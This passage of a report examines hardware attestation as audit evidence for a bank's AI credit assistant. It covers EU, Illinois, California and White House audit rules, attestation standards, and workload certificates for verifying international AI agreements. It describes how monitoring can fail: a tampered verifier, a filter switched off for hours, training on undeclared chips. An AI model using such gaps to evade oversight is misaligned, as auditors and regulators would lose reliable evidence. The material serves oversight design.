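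If the bank can't do any of this, it can deposit its reference values with the auditor before deployment, so the auditor knows that the bank didn't choose them after the dispute began. The bank should name one approved filter for each period, because if it deposited hashes of 40 builds, including the test build, it could later choose whichever suited it.

### Who checks the verifier?

A verifier with bad rules produces bad verdicts even if its operator is honest. Spina and colleagues warn that a misconfigured or tampered verifier could sign false PASS verdicts with full authority. They recommend hashing its policy, including the reference values, checks and thresholds, and adding the hash to the evidence. This is especially important in their design because the verifier runs inside or next to the environment it judges. Intel's guide to its appraisal software likewise calls auditing the policy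 a security requirement.

The auditor could use that hash to detect that the bank had switched off the filter check on 3 March and restored it on 5 March. The hash wouldn't show whether the usual policy was any good, so the auditor would need to read the policy too.

The verifier's own program also needs a reference value, which someone has to write. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) discusses machines that must check each other. If each program contains the other's hash, changing one changes its hash, so the other must change too, and this repeats endlessly. The bank's auditor can avoid this by keeping both hashes outside the machines.

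The remedies replace different statements, and most of the organisations behind them have something to sell:

| Remedy | Whose word it replaces | What remains on trust | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Trust Authority | The host's, about the verdict | Intel's hardware and the policy's author | Intel sells the processors, and free verification makes them more attractive |
| DigiCert with Google Cloud | Google's, to an extent not yet clear | DigiCert's checks and their reference values | DigiCert sells certificates; Google rents out the machines |
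| Reproducible build with source | The bank's, about what a hash represents | The reviewer's competence | The bank may be paying the reviewer |
| Deposit with the auditor | The bank's, about when it chose a value | The quality of the listed program | The auditor's firm may want to keep the bank as a client |
| Measured verifier policy | The verifier's operator's, about which rules applied | The authors of the rules and of the verifier's reference value | Fr0ntierX and Invary, two companies that co-wrote the MITRE framework, own what they contributed |

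### Does attestation only move trust?

Sokolov concedes that hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it", because the auditor must now trust the hardware vendor's endorsements and the verifier's independence. A sceptic could add that the bank has replaced one doubtful statement with several from companies the auditor can't inspect either.

The reply is that these companies have less to gain from the result than the bank does. Sokolov compares attestation to a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. People can trust the recording because neither is the airline. Similarly, the bank benefits if the auditor believes that version 3 and its filter were running, while the chip maker has no stake in whether a freelance translator gets a loan.

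Relying on several outside signers can be safer than relying on the bank, even though each signer adds a chance of error. Suppose the auditor estimates a 20% chance that the bank misreported its software, and a 1% chance of a false statement from each of four outsiders: the chip maker, cloud provider, verifier and log operator. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them made a false statement is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%, compared with 20% for the bank.

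But this applies only to what the outsiders state themselves. If the bank wrote the filter's reference value and issued the assistant's name, the auditor's 20% doubt still applies to both. In Sokolov's comparison, the airline would be telling the investigator what a normal flight looks like.

A company with little stake in the result also has little reason to look closely. By default, Intel will sign a token even for a machine that failed its policy. That is reasonable for a service that leaves decisions to its customers, but nobody at Intel will notice if the bank files the token as a pass. The outsiders also have some stake in the result, because the bank may be paying the cloud provider, the verifier and the auditor. The bank could reduce this problem with a contract that lets the auditor choose the verifier and requires the verifier to report every failure directly to the auditor.

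## What do audit laws and standards ask for?

No law is likely to require the bank to have such a contract. As of October 2026, neither the EU AI Act nor California's two new laws on AI auditing require hardware attestation of a deployed AI system. Law firms' summaries of Illinois's 2026 audit law mention no such requirement, and neither do the published terms of the accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September. But several of these texts require logs or audits, and attested evidence could help with some of that work.

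One of the California laws contains the word "attestation". In the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it refers to the professional standards that American accountants follow when they report on someone else's statements, not to hardware attestation.

### The bank's logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act lists the evaluation of people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The bank both built the assistant and uses it, so it has the duties of a provider and of a deployer. Under Article 12, the assistant must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records should help the bank spot risks and substantial changes and monitor the assistant in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the bank to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the assistant's purpose, and for at least six months. Because it is a bank, it keeps them with the records that financial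 services law already requires.

A six-month period starting on 4 March ends on 4 September. The June auditor would find the log, but an applicant who complained in October might not, unless a longer period applied. For a loan that runs for years, six months arguably doesn't suit the purpose.

None of these duties applied on 4 March 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for credit systems, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. (High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028.) An assistant already in service when the duties start generally comes under them only after a significant change to its design. Replacing version 3 might be such a change.

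Article 12 lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, including the times of each use and the input that led to a match, but it has no such list for credit systems. Under the Act's text, the bank could comply with an ordinary log that it signs itself, which is only grade 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. The bank also doesn't need an outside auditor before it puts the assistant into service, because providers of credit systems carry out their own conformity assessment. A competent authority can demand the logs afterwards, and attestation would then give it a reason to believe them.

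The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions in which a high-risk system played a part. The signed record would help the bank state accurately what the assistant told the loan officer, but it wouldn't show why the model treated quarterly payments as unstable income.

### Audits of frontier developers

Illinois goes further than the EU in requiring outside audits, but its law covers a different group of companies. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it is the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, the biggest companies that build the most advanced models. The bank isn't one, though the publisher of version 3 might be. These developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

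The law firms describe the audit's scope differently. DLA Piper (2026) and Wilson Sonsini say the auditor examines compliance with the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Skadden says the audit covers the act's obligations generally and the developer's internal controls. An earlier version of the bill, on the Illinois General Assembly's website, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so a wrong answer about one translator's income would fall far below the threshold.

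Suppose the publisher of version 3 runs its own chatbot, and its framework commits it to serving only models that have passed a test of whether they help users make chemical weapons. The auditor has to judge whether passing the test is good evidence that a model won't give such help. Attestation could then establish whether the publisher's servers loaded the weights identified in the test report during the year. Wilson Sonsini reports that the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. An auditor could reasonably ask for attestation quotes and reference values under that rule, but the rule wouldn't help if the developer had never collected them.

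The White House accord covers similar ground without legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to do four things:

1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack into systems.
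2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work.
3. Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
4. Appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signatories can choose how to demonstrate this. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common auditor or single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. One auditor might accept interviews and a demonstration, while another might require signed measurements from every server.

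Federal policy could still change. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that a new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October, or by around the start of February 2027. The accord also says it may make sense to turn its steps into law.

### California's rules for the auditor

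California's two laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, mainly regulate auditors. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not expressly require any company to hire one or undergo an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

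Applicants for designation must describe the technologies and methods they propose to use, so a firm could include attestation. An auditor may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but not fees that depend on the result.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit in California without registering with the agency. An audit is covered if it assesses controls that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law, so a private inquiry into one loan might fall outside the definition. The report must include the results and supporting documents, an assessment of whether the company followed its own safety standards, and a description of any material gaps in the evidence or access available to the auditor. Zhao's verdict of "undecidable", given with the name of the missing record, would be a good way to describe such a gap.

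AB 1405 also bars an auditor from evaluating a system or control that it materially designed, implemented or operated for the same company. Several safeguards for the bank's evidence depend on an outsider, and this rule limits which of them the June auditor can provide and still audit. If the auditor's firm had encrypted version 3 and released the key to attested machines, it would have operated one of the controls it now has to judge. Keeping a dated copy of a hash looks much less like operating a control. The safest arrangement is for one firm to run the verifier and the key service, and for another to conduct the audit.

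A registered auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. For attested AI systems, there aren't yet many to follow.

### Published standards and drafts

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. In February, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of AI agents. In the paper, the centre lists SPIFFE among the standards a future project might use and asks how to keep verifiable logs of what agents do. The centre is seeking comments on a possible project, so the paper contains no requirements for a bank to comply with.

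NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. Spina and colleagues draw on the profile's preliminary draft, from December 2025, in their MITRE framework. Even a final version would be voluntary unless a regulator or a contract made it binding.

The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes its finished documents as RFCs. Its drafts can change or expire, and an individual draft may represent only its authors' views. Some RFCs only provide information and are not standards.

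| Document | What it offers an auditor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 9334 | The roles of attester, verifier and relying party | Published in 2023, informational |
| RFC 9683 | A procedure for checking network devices that contain TPMs | Published in 2024, informational |
| RFC 9711, Entity Attestation Token | A format for signed claims about a device | Published in 2025, on the standards track |
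| *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* | A common format for a verifier's ratings | Working-group draft |
| Attestation over TLS | Evidence tied to a connection | Only a use-case document adopted as of September 2026 |
| Krishnan and colleagues' profile for SPIRE | Certificates that depend on the machine's state | Individual draft |
| Sokolov's action evidence package | A record that links an answer to hardware evidence | Individual draft |

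The published documents explain how the bank can describe a machine, but the parts that cover a single session and a single answer are still drafts. Spina and colleagues, whose framework is also a draft, plan to align its verdicts with the common results format later and leave attestation between AI agents to future work. If the bank builds its archive now, it will probably have to convert some of it later, so it should keep the original signed bytes alongside any converted copy.

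### From measurements to signed controls

Auditors often work from a catalogue of controls, the safeguards that a standard expects an organisation to have. The hashes in an attestation quote don't correspond directly to any of these controls. Spina and colleagues propose a method for translating attestation evidence into statements about individual controls in catalogues such as NIST's SP 800-53 and the payment card industry's security standard.

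SP 800-53 contains a control called SI-7, on the integrity of software, firmware and information. It has two main parts. The organisation must use tools to detect unauthorised changes to the software it has listed, and it must take specified actions when it finds any. If the bank's evidence meets the mapped requirement, the appraiser, the component that judges the measurements, signs an assertion with this content:

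- the control's identifier, SI-7
- the evidence that satisfies it, such as the quote and the IMA list
- the time
- the current epoch number, which only ever rises, so that nobody can present an old assertion as a new one
- a digital signature

The evidence can support the first part of SI-7. It may also support the second if the specified action is automatic, such as refusing to renew the assistant's certificate. If the action is to call the head of security, the server has no measurement of what that person did. The bank should therefore state which part of SI-7 an assertion covers, because the label "SI-7" alone would hide this difference.

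For the same reason, Spina and colleagues restrict the method to technical controls that a machine can verify, and exclude staff training, incident response planning and access management policies. The bank's server could hash a loan officer's training certificate or an incident response plan, but the hashes wouldn't show whether the officer had paid attention during the course or whether anyone had practised the plan. The framework describes the mapping as a methodology, not a certification. MITRE plans to develop it further with compliance assessors in a companion document.

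The method is strongest at showing whether a control operated as intended over a period, which is the question in the White House accord. At one assertion a minute, there would be 44,640 assertions for each control in March. If an administrator switched the safety filter off for four hours that month, an auditor who inspected the setting at one random moment in March would have a 0.5% chance of catching it. The assertions would show 240 minutes of failures or gaps, as long as the appraiser measured the setting and somebody outside the bank received the assertions as they were made.

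California requires registered auditors to keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, and some signatures on those documents might not stay secure that long. Spina and colleagues require quantum-resistant signatures on the assertions, but each assertion is based on a report that the processor signs with whatever algorithm the chip maker built in. In 2036, that report might be forgeable even if the assertion still resists forgery. The framework requires operators to disclose which of their algorithms are vulnerable to quantum attacks.

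### Which questions can attested evidence answer?

The table matches questions from these laws, and from the bank's own case, with the eight claims.

| Audit question | Claims | What attested evidence adds | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the approved software run throughout the period? | 1, 2, 3 | Strong evidence, if the checks were frequent | A review of the approved software |
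| Was the filter on? | 3, 7 | Strong evidence, if the machine measured the setting | A test of what the filter blocks |
| Did the company serve the model it had tested? | 4, 5, 7 | A comparison of hashes for the sessions examined | The test report |
| Are the logs unaltered and complete? | 5, 6 | Good evidence against later changes, less on missing sessions | An outside count of sessions |
| Who could have copied the model's weights? | 2, 7 | A record of which machines received the key | Access lists and interviews with administrators |
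| Does the assistant treat freelancers fairly? | 8 | Proof that the tested system is the deployed one | Paired test applications and a comparison of real decisions |
| Could the model help someone make a weapon? | 8 | The same | Behavioural tests by specialists |
| Do loan officers question the assistant's answers? | None | Nothing | Interviews and observation |
| Does the company fix the problems it finds? | 2, 3 in part | The date on which a corrected program first ran | Incident records and interviews |
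| Does the board committee read the reports? | None | Nothing | Minutes and interviews |

The question about the loan officers may matter most to the translator. If the officer had opened the bank statements, the assistant's mistake might have had no effect, and even a perfect bundle can't show whether the officer opened them.

### What a bundle reveals

An evidence bundle contains material that the bank has reason to protect. The record of 4 March includes the applicant's finances and perhaps passages from other documents that the assistant retrieved. The system prompt and filter rules would help a dishonest applicant phrase a request. The IMA list identifies thousands of files by hash, so an attacker could search it for an old library with a known flaw. Registration entries reveal the names of the bank's internal services and where they run.

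Releasing only signed verdicts, as in the MITRE design, would protect details of the server but not the customer data in the records.

The bank can reduce the exposure of that data by hashing each field of a record separately:

**field hash = H(random number || field)**

**record hash = H(field hash 1 || field hash 2 || … || field hash n)**

To hide the applicant's name, the bank gives the auditor that field's hash, and the text and random number for every other field. The auditor can still compute the record hash and compare it with the signed one. The hidden field's random number again prevents the auditor from testing guesses. If a hidden field later turns out to matter, for example because it might contain an injected instruction, the bank can reveal it but can't substitute different text.

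Redaction still needs a rule about who decides what to remove. SB 813 lets a designated verification organisation redact its own filings to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The organisation must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted original for five years. The bank and its auditor could agree on similar terms. In Illinois, by contrast, the auditor sees the unredacted version of what the developer has published, which seems right for an auditor bound to secrecy.

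The ten-year retention period also gives the auditor a reason to copy fewer records. If the auditor copies all 10,000 records from a busy day to check one disputed answer, it may have to protect thousands of other people's financial data until 2036. It could instead copy only the disputed record and its Merkle proof, and inspect any comparison cases on the bank's premises.

### Workload certificates between states

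States that agreed to limit AI development would face a harder version of the confidentiality problem, because neither side would want to show the other its models. Some researchers propose hardware-backed workload certificates, in which AI chips sign statements about the jobs they have run. These statements could be that a group of chips served an approved model, or that a training run stayed below an agreed size, without disclosing the weights or data.

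*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes one version for training. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, which an inspector can retrieve. The developer keeps enough information about its training runs to show how those weights were produced. The scheme also requires governments to monitor the chip supply so that nobody can build up a large untracked stock.

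In their RAND working paper on verifying such agreements, Baker and colleagues also consider rules for deployment. For example, states might want to check that a powerful model goes into wide use only after someone has evaluated its risks. The paper identifies six largely independent approaches to verification. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. The approaches deliberately overlap because a state might defeat any one of them.

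Many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested against attack, and the paper calls for significant progress on a list of research problems before states rely on them. It also calls for guardrails against abuse and the concentration of power, since whoever can inspect every large AI workload could use that access for other purposes.

Large training runs add a technical gap. One job can spread over thousands of chips in many servers, and Spina and colleagues leave the rules for combining evidence from such a job to future work. Even a complete set of certificates would cover only declared chips. A state could train a forbidden model on 5,000 undeclared chips in an unlisted building, and every certificate it handed over would still be valid.
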